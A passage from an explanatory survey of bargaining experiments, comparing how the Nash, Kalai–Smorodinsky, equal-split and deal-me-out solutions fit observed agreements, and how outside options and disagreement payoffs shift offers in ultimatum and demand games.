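| Individual monotonicity | A party does not gain when its own opportunities shrink and the other's best possible result stays the same | Supported, less clearly in Paris |
| Scale invariance | Rescaling one party's payoffs does not change the agreement | Rejected |
| Individual rationality | Each party gets at least its disagreement payoff | 15% of agreements breached it |
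| Midpoint domination | Each party gets at least half the most it could get in any individually rational agreement | Rejected as a general rule: only 33% of agreements in treatment 2 met it |

Treatments 1 and 12 show how the test of irrelevant alternatives worked. In both, every hen laid one egg and each player would get 30 hens without a deal. Treatment 12 added a tax on one player's income above 75 units. The tax does not affect a division of 75 hens each, and 80 of 87 pairs still chose it, as the Nash solution predicts. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution also depends on the most each player could get, which the tax cut from 120 units to 90 for one of them. It therefore gives the taxed player only 66 hens, which no pair agreed on. However, people in equal positions are so strongly drawn to equal shares that a small tax was unlikely to change their choice.

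The efficiency test was also easy to pass, because players could always equalise their earnings without wasting hens. In *Inequality Aversion and Efficiency with Ordinal and Cardinal Social Preferences*, Herreiner and Puppe (2009) put equality and efficiency in conflict by having pairs in Bonn divide four indivisible goods. In one round, a pair could choose a division worth 45 points to each player or one worth 46 to the first and 75 to the second. Fourteen of 23 pairs chose 45 each, although the other division was better for both.

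### Doubling the value of one player's hens

Nash required scale invariance because his theory measures payoffs in utility, a number that represents a person's choices between gambles. Roth and Malouf (1982) explain in *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining* that the zero point and unit of such a scale are arbitrary, as they are for temperature. For a solution to depend only on people's preferences, doubling one person's numbers must not change the agreement. The axiom also lets economists write a wage bargain in terms of pay or utility and get the same answer.

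Treatment 2 was the same as treatment 1 except that one player's hens laid two eggs. If the other player gets h hens, the product that Nash's solution maximises is

(h − 30) × (2 × (150 − h) − 60) = 2 × (h − 30) × (120 − h).

The extra factor of 2 doubles the product for every possible division, so the division with the largest product is still 75 hens each. That would earn one player 75 units and the other 150. Of the 92 pairs that agreed, 15 chose it. In 59 pairs, the player with the less productive hens took 100 hens and the other took 50, so both earned 100 units.

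### Treatment 4 in detail

In treatment 4, the more productive player also had the better disagreement payoff. Without a deal, this player would keep 90 hens laying two eggs each, worth 180 units, and the other would keep 30 hens laying one egg each, worth 30.

Suppose the favoured player gets h hens and so earns 2h, while the other earns 150 − h. Their earnings are equal when h = 50. Their gains over their disagreement payoffs are equal when 2h − 180 = 120 − h, so h = 100. The Nash product, 2 × (h − 90) × (120 − h), is largest when h = 105, which is also the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution here. Equal earnings would give the favoured player 100 units, less than the disagreement payoff of 180, so deal-me-out gives that player 90 hens and the other player 60.

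The Nash solution and equal gains coincide when the sum of money is fixed, but they differ here because each hen that moves from one farm to the other changes the total amount of money.

| Rule | Hens | Earnings | Agreements, out of 82 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal division of the money | 50 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 20 |
| Deal-me-out | 90 / 60 | 180 / 60 | 13 |
| Equal gains | 100 / 50 | 200 / 50 | 16 |
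| Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky | 105 / 45 | 210 / 45 | 1 |

Another nine pairs agreed on 75 hens each, and the remaining agreements were spread over other splits. In 43 of the 82 agreements, the favoured player earned less than the 180 units they could have had by quitting. Favoured players got 77 hens on average, 13 fewer than they would have had without a deal.

Treatment 11 had the same disagreement allocation of 90 and 30 hens, but every hen laid one egg, and the favoured player got 96 hens on average. Under scale invariance, doubling the value of that player's hens should have made no difference, but the player got about 18 fewer hens when their value was doubled. Practice may explain some of this gap, since treatment 11 came seven rounds later.

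Treatment 11 is also a reason not to read too much into the 16 equal-gains agreements in treatment 4. The most common agreement in treatment 11, reached in 25 of 76 cases, was again 100 hens and 50, though none of these rules predicts it there. Some pairs probably chose it because the numbers were round.

### Ranking the solutions

Navarro and Veszteg ranked the solutions in two ways, by how many agreements matched each one exactly and by how far the agreements were from it on average. The last column below converts these distances into the approximate number of hens by which each player's allocation differed from the solution. The proportional solution, which they also tested, divides earnings in the same ratio as the disagreement payoffs.

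| Solution | Exact matches | Average miss, in hens |
|---|---|---|
| Equal division of the money | 45.5% | 14.5 |
| Deal-me-out | 43.0% | 8.3 |
| Nash | 27.7% | 12.2 |
| Equal gains | 24.4% | 10.7 |
| Proportional | 19.3% | 16.2 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 12.7% | 12.2 |

Equal division is the most frequent agreement, but it ranks second to last by average distance from the actual agreements. It predicts very well until an equal split requires one player to give up a lot, and then it can be wrong by 50 hens or more. The eighth treatment accounts for much of this error. Without it, equal division would miss by about 11 hens on average and rank ahead of the Nash solution, though deal-me-out would still be the closest.

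The 28 per cent figure also overstates how well the Nash solution fits, because more than half of its exact matches come from treatments 1 and 12, where it gives each bargainer 75 hens, the same as an equal division.

Equal division and deal-me-out make the same prediction in seven of the 12 treatments. In the other five, where equal earnings would leave one player below their disagreement payoff, equal division matched only 20 per cent of agreements and deal-me-out 14 per cent. Deal-me-out does well in those treatments when measured by distance from the actual agreements, partly because its prediction lies between those of the other rules. When some pairs choose equality and others choose something close to the Nash solution, a prediction in the middle is never very wrong, even if few pairs choose it.

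Treatment 11 shows this most clearly. Each hen was worth one egg to either player, so pairs were simply dividing 150 units, with disagreement payoffs of 90 and 30. Split-the-difference gives 105 and 45, deal-me-out gives 90 and 60, and the equal split gives 75 each. Fifteen pairs chose split-the-difference, 14 chose the equal split, and only three chose deal-me-out. Split-the-difference was also slightly more accurate, missing by about 10 hens on average, compared with between 11 and 12 for deal-me-out. The Nash solution's worst misses all came in treatments where a hen was worth more to one player than to the other. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence against using the Nash solution when the parties value the same thing differently than against using split-the-difference to divide a sum of money.

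Navarro and Veszteg repeated the experiment with 84 new players, who divided tokens with changing exchange rates, to check that the farm story was not responsible for the results. Deal-me-out and equal division again had the most exact matches, and deal-me-out was again the closest solution on average.

### Accepting less than the disagreement payoff

In Paris and Tokyo, 158 pairs reached agreements that breach individual rationality, 148 of them in the five treatments where equal earnings conflict with it. Theorists have rarely thought that individual rationality needed defending. Kalai and Smorodinsky ignored agreements that breach it because it is "impossible that both players will agree into such a solution". The table lists the five treatments in the order people played them, with the favoured player's payoff first.

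| Treatment | Disagreement payoffs | Equal division | Share of disagreement payoff given up | Equal divisions among agreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 120 / 60 | 100 / 100 | 17% | 44% |
| 4 | 180 / 30 | 100 / 100 | 44% | 24% |
| 7 | 180 / 30 | 100 / 100 | 44% | 14% |
| 8 | 180 / 30 | 68 / 69 | 62% | 0% |
| 11 | 90 / 30 | 75 / 75 | 17% | 18% |

These players could have quit at any moment and kept the larger sum. In just over half of the breaches, the weaker player had opened by proposing equal earnings and then refused to take less. Players could also offer reasons or promises in the chat. One player in Paris persuaded a partner to accept less than the disagreement payoff by suggesting that they could even things out in a later round, although the experimenters gave everyone a new partner each round.

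Navarro and Veszteg conjecture that people who value equality will give up only a limited amount for it. They pool the treatments by cost and find equal divisions in 32 per cent of agreements when equality costs the favoured player 17 per cent of the disagreement payoff, in about 19 per cent when it costs 44 per cent, and in none when it costs 62 per cent. If there is a cut-off, it lies between 44 and 62 per cent. But with only three levels of cost, the results fit a gradual decline equally well, and they call for a new design to locate the limit.

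Factors other than cost also changed between treatments. Treatments 3 and 11 had the same percentage cost, but equal divisions were more than twice as common in treatment 3. Treatments 4 and 7 differed only in a tax that should not have mattered, yet equal divisions were less common in treatment 7. Practice could explain both differences, as Binmore's account would suggest, but because the treatments ran in a fixed order, its effect cannot be separated from other causes.

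Treatment 8 was also unusual because the weaker player paid the tax on income above 45 units. Raising that player from 30 units to 69 therefore cost the favoured player 112 units, almost three for each unit gained. In treatment 4, giving the weaker player 70 cost the favoured player 80. A player who cared about the total as well as equality would have refused in treatment 8, whatever the percentage.

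Equality in treatment 8 also required an awkward split of 116 hens to 34. Three pairs agreed on 115 to 35, which earned them 68 and 70 units and so does not count as an equal division. Equality on those terms was still rare, but it did occur.

These percentages exclude the pairs that failed to agree, which were 13 to 23 per cent of pairs in these five treatments. A favoured player who insisted on more than equality, and whose partner would not accept less, received the disagreement payoff and was excluded from the percentages. Such refusals by the weaker player accounted for 64 per cent of failures across all treatments. The percentages therefore overstate how willing favoured players in general were to accept equality at a loss.

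Even so, equal splits were more common in Paris and Tokyo than among pairs with a dominant player in Aberdeen. They made up 18 per cent of agreements in treatment 11, the closest comparison, against 5 to 8 per cent among those pairs. Unlike Anbarci and Feltovich's players, the players in Paris and Tokyo had not earned their disagreement payoffs, so they may have felt less entitled to them.

### Would people still equalise money they could not see?

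The players in Paris and Tokyo always knew what their partners would earn, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have kept to scale invariance without that information. Earlier experiments provide some evidence on this question.

Roth and Malouf describe a test by Rudy Nydegger and Guillermo Owen in which pairs sat at a table and divided 60 poker chips, each worth one cent to one player and two cents to the other. All ten pairs gave 40 chips to the first player and 20 to the second, so each player received 40 cents. In a 1979 experiment, Roth and Malouf varied whether players knew each other's prizes. Pairs divided 100 lottery tickets, each giving its holder a 1 per cent chance of winning a prize of $1.25 for one player and $3.75 for the other. When both players knew both prizes, the player with the smaller prize got on average about 35 more tickets than the other. When each knew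 only their own prize, they split the tickets almost equally.

Using lottery tickets instead of money also avoids the problem that a person's satisfaction may not rise in proportion to the money they receive. A self-interested player who prefers the prize to nothing should value 40 tickets exactly twice as much as 20, whatever their attitude to risk.

Hiding the prizes seems to restore scale invariance, but Roth and Malouf suspected that the players had merely equalised the one quantity they could both see. Their 1982 experiment tested this with chips. In some games, both players could see that each chip for player 2 used up as much of the available total as two chips for player 1. Scale invariance then required player 1 to get 37.5 more chips than player 2. Players who knew only the value of their own chips instead agreed on roughly equal numbers of chips, with an average difference of between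 2 and 7.

Herreiner and Puppe found something similar when they told players how each ranked the possible bundles of goods but not what the bundles were worth. Many pairs then looked for a division that gave each player a bundle at about the same place in their own ranking.

A later experiment, *On welfarism and scale invariance* (Navarro and Veszteg, 2025), varied the information in its own kind of bargaining problem. Scale invariance held when the relevant information was private. In general, changing the zero point of the payoff scale did not alter agreements, but changing its unit did. Visible money payoffs therefore seem to cause much of the rejection in Paris and Tokyo. Roth and Malouf's experiment with chips suggests that when people can't see money payoffs, they may equalise some other quantity instead of bargaining over utility as Nash assumed.

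A defender of Nash could reply that none of this tests his axiom, which is about utility, not money. If players dislike earning more or less than their partners, doubling one player's eggs also changes how unequal each division is, so it does more than rescale that player's utility. The conclusions of the 2025 study are therefore conditional on players being selfish. This reply protects the axiom, but predicting an agreement then requires knowing how much each party cares about the other's payoff, which Nash's formula does not supply.

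## Take-it-or-leave-it offers when both sides have outside options

The bargainers in Paris and Tokyo had equal rights to make and refuse proposals. In the ultimatum game, the proposer has nearly all the formal power. The proposer names a division of the cake, and the responder can only accept or refuse it. If the responder refuses, the game ends and both players receive their outside options, which are therefore also their disagreement payoffs.

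A responder who cares only about money accepts anything above their outside option. Suppose the cake is £10, the proposer's outside option is £4 and the responder's is £1. The proposer should offer £1, or a penny more, and keep about £9. If the responder's option rises to £3, the offer should rise to £3. If the proposer's option rises to £6 instead, the offer should stay at £1, because the responder's option is still £1.

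The predicted responsiveness is still 1, but all of it comes from the responder's outside option. In the demand game and in unstructured bargaining, half is predicted to come from each player's disagreement payoff.

### Eleven pairs of outside options in Bonn

In 2004, Kohnz and Hennig-Schmidt had 80 people in Bonn play the ultimatum game over 22 tokens, worth €13.20. Each pair faced 11 combinations of outside options in random order. The players learned nothing about each other's choices until the end, when the experimenters paid them for one of the 11 games. Responders stated the smallest offer they would accept while proposers were choosing their offers, so the data show which offers each responder would have refused, whether or not the proposer made them.

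In half the pairs, the responder had the larger outside option in almost every game, and in the other half the proposer did. The table gives average results, in tokens, for some of the games in which at most one player had an outside option. The refusal rates come from comparing every proposer's offer with every responder's minimum in the same group.

| Size of the option | Responder has it: offer | Smallest acceptable offer | Refused | Proposer has it: offer | Smallest acceptable offer | Refused |
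|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.10 | 9.85 | 37% | 10.10 | 10.55 | 23% |
| 4 | 9.70 | 10.95 | 43% | 6.80 | 8.35 | 54% |
| 8 | 11.45 | 11.60 | 46% | 6.55 | 8.50 | 62% |
| 12 | 13.10 | 12.85 | 41% | 4.20 | 6.45 | 68% |
| 16 | 15.80 | 15.95 | 44% | 3.60 | 5.15 | 57% |

If everyone cared only about money, a 16-token outside option would raise offers from about 0 to 16 tokens if the responder had it, and leave them near 0 if the proposer had it. In a regression that controls for when each pair played the game without options, the responder's option instead raised offers by 5.7 tokens and the proposer's lowered them by 5.7, a little over a third of the option's value in each case. Adding the two effects gives a responsiveness of 0.71, but this overstates how well the theory did, because half of it comes from the proposer's option, which the theory predicts would have no effect. Options of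 2 tokens made no statistically significant difference.

The pattern was similar when both players had outside options. With the proposer's option fixed at 6 tokens, raising the responder's from 4 to 8 increased the average offer by only 1.05 tokens, rather than the predicted 4. With the responder's option fixed at 6, raising the proposer's from 4 to 8 reduced the average offer by 1.85 tokens, although it was predicted to have no effect. Each average comes from only 20 proposers, so the exact sizes of these changes are uncertain.

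Earlier experiments that Kohnz reviews had similar results. Marc Knez and Colin Camerer gave proposers an outside option of $3 in a game over how to split $10, and gave responders an outside option of either $2 or $4. Raising the responder's option from $2 to $4 increased the average offer by 45 cents and the average minimum demand by 69 cents. Nancy Buchan, Rachel Croson and Eric Johnson gave some proposers an outside option worth 20 per cent of the amount being divided and gave responders nothing. Offers were about 5 percentage points lower when proposers had the option, in both the United States and Japan.

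Letting one side make the only offer therefore doesn't remove the under-response found in more evenly matched games. The responder can only accept or refuse, but a refusal destroys the whole surplus, and the proposer has to guess which offers will be refused.

Earlier games seem to have affected how people in Bonn played later ones. The game without outside options was the same for both groups, but 90 per cent of proposers offered an equal split in the group where proposers usually had the better outside option, compared with 60 per cent in the other group. When this game came late in the sequence, proposers in the second group offered about 3 tokens less and responders demanded nearly 2 tokens more. Kohnz suggests that proposers who had repeatedly been at a disadvantage bargained harder once the disadvantage disappeared.

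### Why a proposer's own option can matter

The prediction that proposers ignore their own outside options assumes that they know the smallest offer the responder will accept. If they don't, even a completely selfish proposer should consider their own option, because it determines how much they lose if the responder refuses. A proposer who offers 4 of the 22 tokens risks losing 18 if they have no outside option, but only 6 if they have one worth 12, so the second proposer should be more willing to risk a low offer.

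Suppose a proposer with an outside option of d thinks the responder's minimum is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 11 tokens. An offer of s then has a chance of s/11 of being high enough, and if the responder accepts it, the proposer gains 22 − s − d over the outside option. The proposer should maximise

(22 − s − d) × s/11,

which gives s = (22 − d)/2. The best offer is 11 tokens without an outside option, 7 with an option of 8, and 3 with an option of 16. These offers are the same as split-the-difference, although the proposer in this example cares nothing about fairness. They are also close to the average offers in Bonn, which were 10.10, 6.55 and 3.60.

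The example is too simple to explain the results fully, since the responders' minimum demands were not evenly spread and fell as the proposer's outside option grew. But it shows that an experimenter cannot infer a concern for fairness just because proposers respond to their own outside options.

The responders' demands are harder to reconcile with selfishness. A selfish responder with no outside option should accept a single token, whatever the proposer could get elsewhere. In Bonn, responders without an outside option demanded about 10 tokens on average when the proposer had none either, and about 5 when the proposer had one worth 16. They may have settled for less because a refusal hurts a proposer with an outside option less. Buchan and her co-authors found the same pattern among American responders, who lowered their average minimum from 38 to 33 per cent of the cake when the proposer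 had an outside option, but Japanese responders raised theirs from 39 to 44 per cent.

Fischer (2005), in *Inequality Aversion in Ultimatum Games with Asymmetric Conflict Payoffs*, found that models of inequality aversion mostly predicted behaviour in such games well. In Bonn, however, responders often demanded more than the Fehr–Schmidt model allows. In that model, a responder without an outside option never demands more than half of what remains after subtracting the proposer's outside option, however much they dislike getting less than the proposer. When the proposer's outside option was 12 tokens, this limit was 5, but the least that responders would accept averaged 6.45.

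At the other extreme, some proposers offered less than the responder would have received by refusing, and some responders were willing to accept less. When the responder had an outside option of 16 tokens, the average offer and the average minimum demand were both slightly below 16. These responders were like the favoured players in Paris and Tokyo who agreed to equal earnings at a loss.

### Refusing a gain of 2

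An experiment by Armin Falk, Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher, which Kohnz also describes, can be used to check whether theorists can safely subtract the outside options and study only the surplus. In one version, the cake was 20, the responder had an outside option of 10 and the proposer had none. The proposer could offer 12 or 15. In the other, the cake was 10, neither player had an outside option, and the proposer could offer 2 or 5.

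The two versions are identical once the responder's 10 is subtracted. In both, if the responder refuses the lower offer, the responder loses 2 and the proposer loses 8. But 56 per cent of responders refused the lower offer when it was 2 out of 10, and only 24 per cent refused it when it was 12 out of 20. Responders evidently considered the total amounts as well as what they stood to gain. This supports Anbarci and Feltovich's conjecture that people would bargain differently over the same surplus if they received their disagreement payoffs beforehand, but does not test it directly.

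Responders who refused 12 got only 10, but these refusals were not just mistakes, since only 4 per cent refused 15. Falk and his co-authors attributed them to spite, a wish to stay as far ahead of the other player as possible. Accepting 12 would have cut the responder's lead from 10 to 4, whereas accepting 15 would have left it at 10. Kohnz points out that a sense of fairness could have the same effect. Responders who think the 10 is already theirs and only the other 10 should be shared will see 15 as fair and 12 as an insult.

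### Three versions of equity

Disagreement about which division is fair could also explain why responders refused so many offers in these games. In ultimatum games without outside options, responders refuse about 20 per cent of offers. They refused 45 to 48 per cent in Knez and Camerer's study. In Bonn, they refused an average of 39 per cent when the responder usually had the better outside option and 52 per cent when the proposer usually did.

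Hennig-Schmidt, Irlenbusch and colleagues (2013), in *Self-Serving Use of Equity Rules in Bargaining with Asymmetric Outside Options*, started from an equity principle that Reinhard Selten had formulated in 1978. According to this principle, the parties should receive amounts in proportion to their weights:

r₁/w₁ = r₂/w₂.

Here r₁ and r₂ are the amounts each party receives from the sum being shared, and w₁ and w₂ are the weights. The principle does not fix the weights or the sum to be shared, so people can apply it in different ways. With a cake of £10 and outside options of £4 for the proposer and £1 for the responder, three versions give the following results.

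| Rule | Sum to be shared | Weights | Proposer / responder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | £10 | 1 and 1 | £5 / £5 |
| Split-the-difference | £5, after each keeps their option | 1 and 1 | £6.50 / £3.50 |
| Proportional split | £10 | 4 and 1 | £8 / £2 |

A proposer who favours the proportional split offers £2. If the responder believes in equal shares and will accept no less than £5, they refuse and the two lose £5 between them, though both may think they were being fair.

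Only 43 per cent of all offers matched any of the three rules. Hennig-Schmidt and colleagues also found that proposers switched between rules, tending to follow whichever gave them the most money, and that responders behaved similarly. The equity principle therefore limits people's demands less than it might seem to. In the example, a proposer can justify any of three offers between £2 and £5.

In the earlier Bonn averages, too, proposers came close to splitting the difference only when that favoured them. When the proposer had an outside option of 8 tokens, splitting the difference would have given the responder 7, and proposers offered 6.55 on average. When the responder had the 8 tokens, splitting the difference would have given the responder 15, but proposers offered an average of 11.45, close to half the cake.

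However, self-serving views of fairness alone do not make bargaining fail. Kohnz proves, in an inequality-aversion model where players can disagree about what is fair, that there is always some division both prefer to their outside options. A proposer who knows the responder's view can offer enough to secure agreement. If the proposer knows how strongly the responder dislikes unfair treatment, bargaining breaks down only when the proposer wrongly assumes that the responder shares their idea of fairness. Uncertainty about the responder can also cause refusals, and the Bonn results do not distinguish between the two causes.

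Equal splits became less common as outside options grew, but the experiments differ on how large an option has to be to have this effect. In the Bonn experiment of 2004, a small option was enough, especially if it belonged to the proposer. Hennig-Schmidt and her co-authors used a cake of 240 tokens, and equal offers were significantly less frequent than in the baseline game when either player's option was 150 tokens, but not when it was 90. An equal share was 120 tokens, so this result resembles the one in Aberdeen, where an equal split lost most of its appeal once half the cake was worth less than one player's disagreement payoff.

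### Do proposers bargain in their heads?

A proposer in an ultimatum game might work out an offer by imagining how a more balanced negotiation would end. This idea, called as-if bargaining, implies that people should make similar demands in the ultimatum game and in the Nash demand game. Fischer, Güth and Pull tested this implication in *Is there As-if-Bargaining?* by comparing the ultimatum game with their two-demand variant of the Nash demand game over eleven pairs of disagreement payoffs.

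Proposers' average demands differed significantly between the two games, and so did their reactions to changes in the disagreement payoffs, although a minority of players behaved the same way in both. The rules about who moves first therefore affected most people's demands, though less than theory predicts.

The generalised Nash solution, which lets the stronger bargainer take more than half the surplus, did not fit either game. The selfish prediction for the ultimatum game is the extreme case, where the proposer takes the whole surplus. The predicted responsiveness is still 1, so unequal bargaining power cannot explain a smaller response in this game either.

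How much smaller it was is uncertain. Anbarci and Feltovich estimate that responsiveness in the ultimatum game was 76 per cent of the predicted level, close to their estimates for the other game. But a 2011 draft of their work put the study's result near 0.4. Fischer, Güth and Pull also found a significant difference in reactions between the two games, which is hard to reconcile with such similar figures. Three-quarters is therefore best treated as a rough estimate. For the experiment by Hennig-Schmidt and her co-authors, Anbarci and Feltovich give lower figures, 45 per cent of the predicted response for offers and 55 per cent for responders' minimum demands.

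## What the experiments share and where they differ

The estimates of responsiveness so far range from about a quarter of the predicted level to nearly all of it. Some of this spread comes from differences in the rules, because the same sum can be a true disagreement payoff in one game and only an outside option in another. Three older experiments add conditions the others lack: face-to-face bargaining, many combinations of rules, and a chance to leave before hearing what the other side wants.

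### Equal splits at a heavy loss

Elizabeth Hoffman and Matthew Spitzer (1982) had pairs bargain freely and face to face over a known sum, with chance deciding which player had the stronger position. According to Anbarci and Feltovich, the favoured player would get between 79 and 85 per cent of the sum without a deal, and the other would get 8 per cent or nothing. Split-the-difference gives the favoured player roughly 87 to 93 per cent. A substantial number of pairs split the sum equally instead, which left the favoured player with 37 to 41 per cent less than the disagreement payoff.

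Hoffman and Spitzer's players sat across from each other, and pairs that agreed had to sign a joint record of the deal. James Andreoni and Douglas Bernheim later found that people divide money more equally when others can blame them, rather than luck, for an unequal split. Hoffman and Spitzer's favoured players may therefore have given up money to avoid looking greedy.

In a 1985 experiment, Hoffman and Spitzer gave the stronger position to the winner of a game of skill in some sessions and assigned it at random in others. They also varied whether the instructions made clear that using the position was acceptable. Players exploited their advantage only when they had won it and had been told they could use it, and the instructions had a larger effect than winning. Even then, favoured players earned less on average than they would have without a deal.

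### Thirty-two versions of one game

Kahn and Murnighan (1993), in *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options*, tested all 32 combinations of five features of an alternating-offers game: how fast the cake shrank, how likely the talks were to break down, the second player's outside option, whether a player could opt out unilaterally, and who moved first. Theory makes 16 different predictions for these combinations, and behaviour changed 48 to 88 per cent as much as the predictions did.

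Kahn and Murnighan nevertheless concluded that their results largely refuted the theory. Behaviour can shift in the direction a theory predicts and still not match its predictions. For example, if the theory predicts shares of 50 and 80 per cent in two games and players settle at 58 and 73 per cent, the shift is half as large as predicted and neither share is correct. In Kahn and Murnighan's study, players without an outside option demanded more than the theory predicted, and players with one seemed to expect this.

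The range of 48 to 88 per cent is a poor guide to the effect of disagreement payoffs because it also reflects four other features. We also can't tell from it whether people ignored the outside options that, in theory, they should ignore.

### Deals lost to hard bargaining

In *Hard Bargains and Lost Opportunities* (1995), Binmore, Proulx and colleagues studied a game in which two players divide a cake. Player 1 claims a share while player 2 simultaneously either claims a share or opts out. If player 2 opts out, player 2 gets a fixed payment and player 1 gets nothing. If player 2 stays in and the claims fit within the cake, each player gets their claim plus half of anything left over. If the claims exceed the cake, both get nothing.

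Theories that stress efficiency predict that player 2 will stay in. Players commonly stayed in when the payment was small but frequently opted out when it was larger. Binmore, Proulx and colleagues (1998) also report that pairs often failed to reach an efficient outcome.

The size of the opt-out payment affects whether player 2 should bargain. Suppose the cake is £10 and player 2 thinks that player 1 will claim either £5 or £7. Claiming £3 guarantees player 2 at least £3, and brings £4 if player 1 claims £5. If opting out pays £1, player 2 should stay in. If it pays £4, claiming £3 is no better than leaving, and claiming £5 is worth the risk only if player 2 is more than 80 per cent sure that player 1 will claim £5. A less confident player 2 should take the £4, although the pair then loses £6.

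Player 1 may keep claiming too much even with experience. When player 2 opts out, player 1 would have got nothing even with a smaller claim, so the loss gives player 1 no immediate reason to claim less. Binmore and his co-authors argue that trial and error is better at teaching people to compete for a large share than to leave the other side enough to stay.

In a more recent experiment, Heggedal, Helland and Knutsen (2022) studied bargainers who could gain by imitating an obstinate type, someone who never retreats from an aggressive demand. Such imitation delays agreement. In theory, outside options remove the incentive to imitate, so two rational bargainers settle at once. In the experiment, the options reduced imitation and delay, but only when players shared an idea of which demands counted as obstinate. Here too, players took the options too often, and outcomes were no more efficient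 than without them, which Heggedal and colleagues attribute to a concern for fairness.

### The results side by side

The table compares the main experiments on how disagreement payoffs affect shares. A single number in the last column is the responsiveness or an approximation to it.

| Experiment | Procedure | How disagreement arises | Payoff above half the cake? | Prediction | Measured response |
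|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffman and Spitzer, 1982 | Free bargaining, face to face | No agreement | Always | Favoured player gets 87–93% | Many equal splits |
| London, 1989 | Alternating offers, shrinking cake | Player 2 leaves | Yes, with £4 of £7 | £2 has no effect; £4 gives player 2 57% | Cluster at half with £2; mostly nearer to 57% than to 79% with £4 |
| London, 1991 | Alternating offers | A player leaves, or chance ends the talks | Yes, with 64% | A payoff of 36% matters only if chance can end the talks | No estimate; ideas of fairness moved towards each game's outcomes |
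| Bonn, 2004 | Ultimatum game | Responder refuses | Yes, up to 16 of 22 tokens | 1, all from the responder's option | 0.71, half from each player's option |
| Fischer, Güth and Pull, 2007 | Demand game with fallback demands | Incompatible fallback demands | Rarely | 1 | 0.71–0.78 |
| Random payoffs, 2013 | Demand game | Incompatible demands | No | 1 | 0.4 |
| Random payoffs, 2013 | Unstructured bargaining | Deadline, or a player quits | No | 1 | 0.6 |
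| Hennig-Schmidt and co-authors, 2013 | Ultimatum game | Responder refuses | Yes, up to 150 of 240 tokens | 1 | 0.45 for offers, 0.55 for minimum demands |
| Aberdeen, 2017 | Demand game | Incompatible demands | In 24% of games | 1 | 0.27; 0.70 with dominant power |
| Aberdeen, 2017 | Unstructured bargaining | Deadline, or a player quits | In 24% of games | 1 | 0.67; 0.82 with dominant power |
| Paris and Tokyo, 2020 | Unstructured bargaining with chat | Deadline, or a player quits | In some treatments | 1 | About 0.7 |

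The figure for Paris and Tokyo is a rough calculation from Navarro and Veszteg's results. When every hen was equally productive and both players had 30 hens to fall back on, nearly all pairs took 75 each. When one player had 90 to fall back on, that player got 96 on average. Raising a player's disagreement payoff by 60 hens added 21 to that player's share, while theory predicts 30. The comparison includes only pairs that reached agreement and only changes in the player's own disagreement payoff. One treatment also came at the start of the session and the other at the end.

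Every estimate in the table is below 1 where theory predicts 1. Anbarci and Feltovich found the same when they reviewed earlier work, in which nobody reported an excessive response.

In both of Anbarci and Feltovich's experiments, divisions responded more to disagreement payoffs in free bargaining than in the Nash demand game. Brian Skyrms and Binmore have argued that the demand game already contains what is strategically important about bargaining, but if so, the two procedures should produce similar divisions. Economists who apply the Nash formula to wages or prices usually have free bargaining in mind, while experimenters often test it with something closer to the demand game. Anbarci and Feltovich suggest that this mismatch may explain some of the theory's apparent failures.

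### An empty threat and a true disagreement payoff

The experiments test two different claims. One is that people ignore an outside option when taking it would leave them worse off than the deal they can expect. The £2 games of 1989 test this directly, as do the 1991 games in which player 2 could choose to leave for 36 per cent of the cake. Strategic theory predicts that such an option won't change the division, so an unchanged division supports the theory.

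The other claim is that disagreement payoffs have their full effect on the division when players receive them automatically if they fail to agree, without anyone having to carry out a threat. The demand games, the unstructured bargaining and the ultimatum games all test this claim, and all three provide evidence against it. The theory fails in these games if the division stays the same when the disagreement payoffs change.

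Pooling the two kinds of result would hide the failure. For example, bargainers might always gain 30p from each extra pound they could get without a deal, whatever the rules. The predicted gain is zero when the pound is an empty threat and 50p when it is a true disagreement payoff, so these bargainers would respond too much in the first game and too little in the second. But their average gain of 30p would look close to the average prediction of 25p.

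The evidence for the first claim is also weaker than the evidence against the second. About 44 per cent of Binmore and colleagues' £2 games in London ended near half the cake. In Aberdeen, pairs without dominant power split equally in 42 per cent of their agreements in unstructured bargaining and 54 per cent in the demand game, although theory predicted that they would respond fully to disagreement payoffs. We would therefore expect a cluster near half in London whether or not the students saw that the £2 threat was empty.

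The £4 games and Sloof's comparison of games that differ in who may leave and when are stronger evidence that a threat's credibility matters. But in Weg and Zwick's games, the right to quit and get nothing protected weaker players from very unequal divisions. People seem to give empty threats less weight than credible ones, but still some weight.

### How far each explanation reaches

Credible threats can explain why the rules for leaving change what people settle for, but they cannot explain a weak response to payoffs that arrive without a threat. They also do not explain Hoffman and Spitzer's results. Many favoured players accepted half the cake, even though they could credibly have refused it because they would have received about 80 per cent without a deal.

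The attraction of an equal split explains more of the table. It accounts for the jump in responsiveness in the Aberdeen demand game when one player had dominant power, and it may account for the whole shortfall in free bargaining. If the 42 per cent of agreements that were equal splits ignored the disagreement payoffs and all the others responded fully, average responsiveness would be about 0.58. Anbarci and Feltovich measured 0.68 among these agreements. Their figure could be higher because pairs with similar disagreement payoffs were more likely to split equally, so the average share rises faster as the gap widens.

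The same calculation for the demand game gives 0.46, well above the measured 0.25, so even the pairs that avoided an equal split must have responded weakly. Strategic uncertainty is the natural explanation, and it also explains why player 2 left so often in the 1998 game.

But uncertainty cannot be the whole explanation either. Responders in the ultimatum game experiment by Hennig-Schmidt and her co-authors had nothing to guess when they stated the smallest offer they would accept, yet their minimum demands also changed too little.

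A dislike of inequality fits these responders better, and it fits the players in Paris and Tokyo who accepted equal earnings at a loss. Models of this dislike usually include only the final amounts, but people care about more than that. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher gave responders an offer of 20 per cent of the cake and varied the one other offer the proposer could have made. Responders refused the 20 per cent much more often when the alternative was an equal split than when it would have given them nothing, 80 per cent or the same 20 per cent.

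Vittoria Levati and her co-authors found another sign that equality is special. They asked people to rank possible divisions, and the rankings were much more likely to have more than one peak if an equal split was available. For example, someone might rank keeping 90 per cent and keeping 50 per cent above keeping 70 or 60. Such a ranking is inconsistent with self-interest and with nearly all standard models of concern for others. It makes sense if people treat equal division as a rule that they either follow or break.

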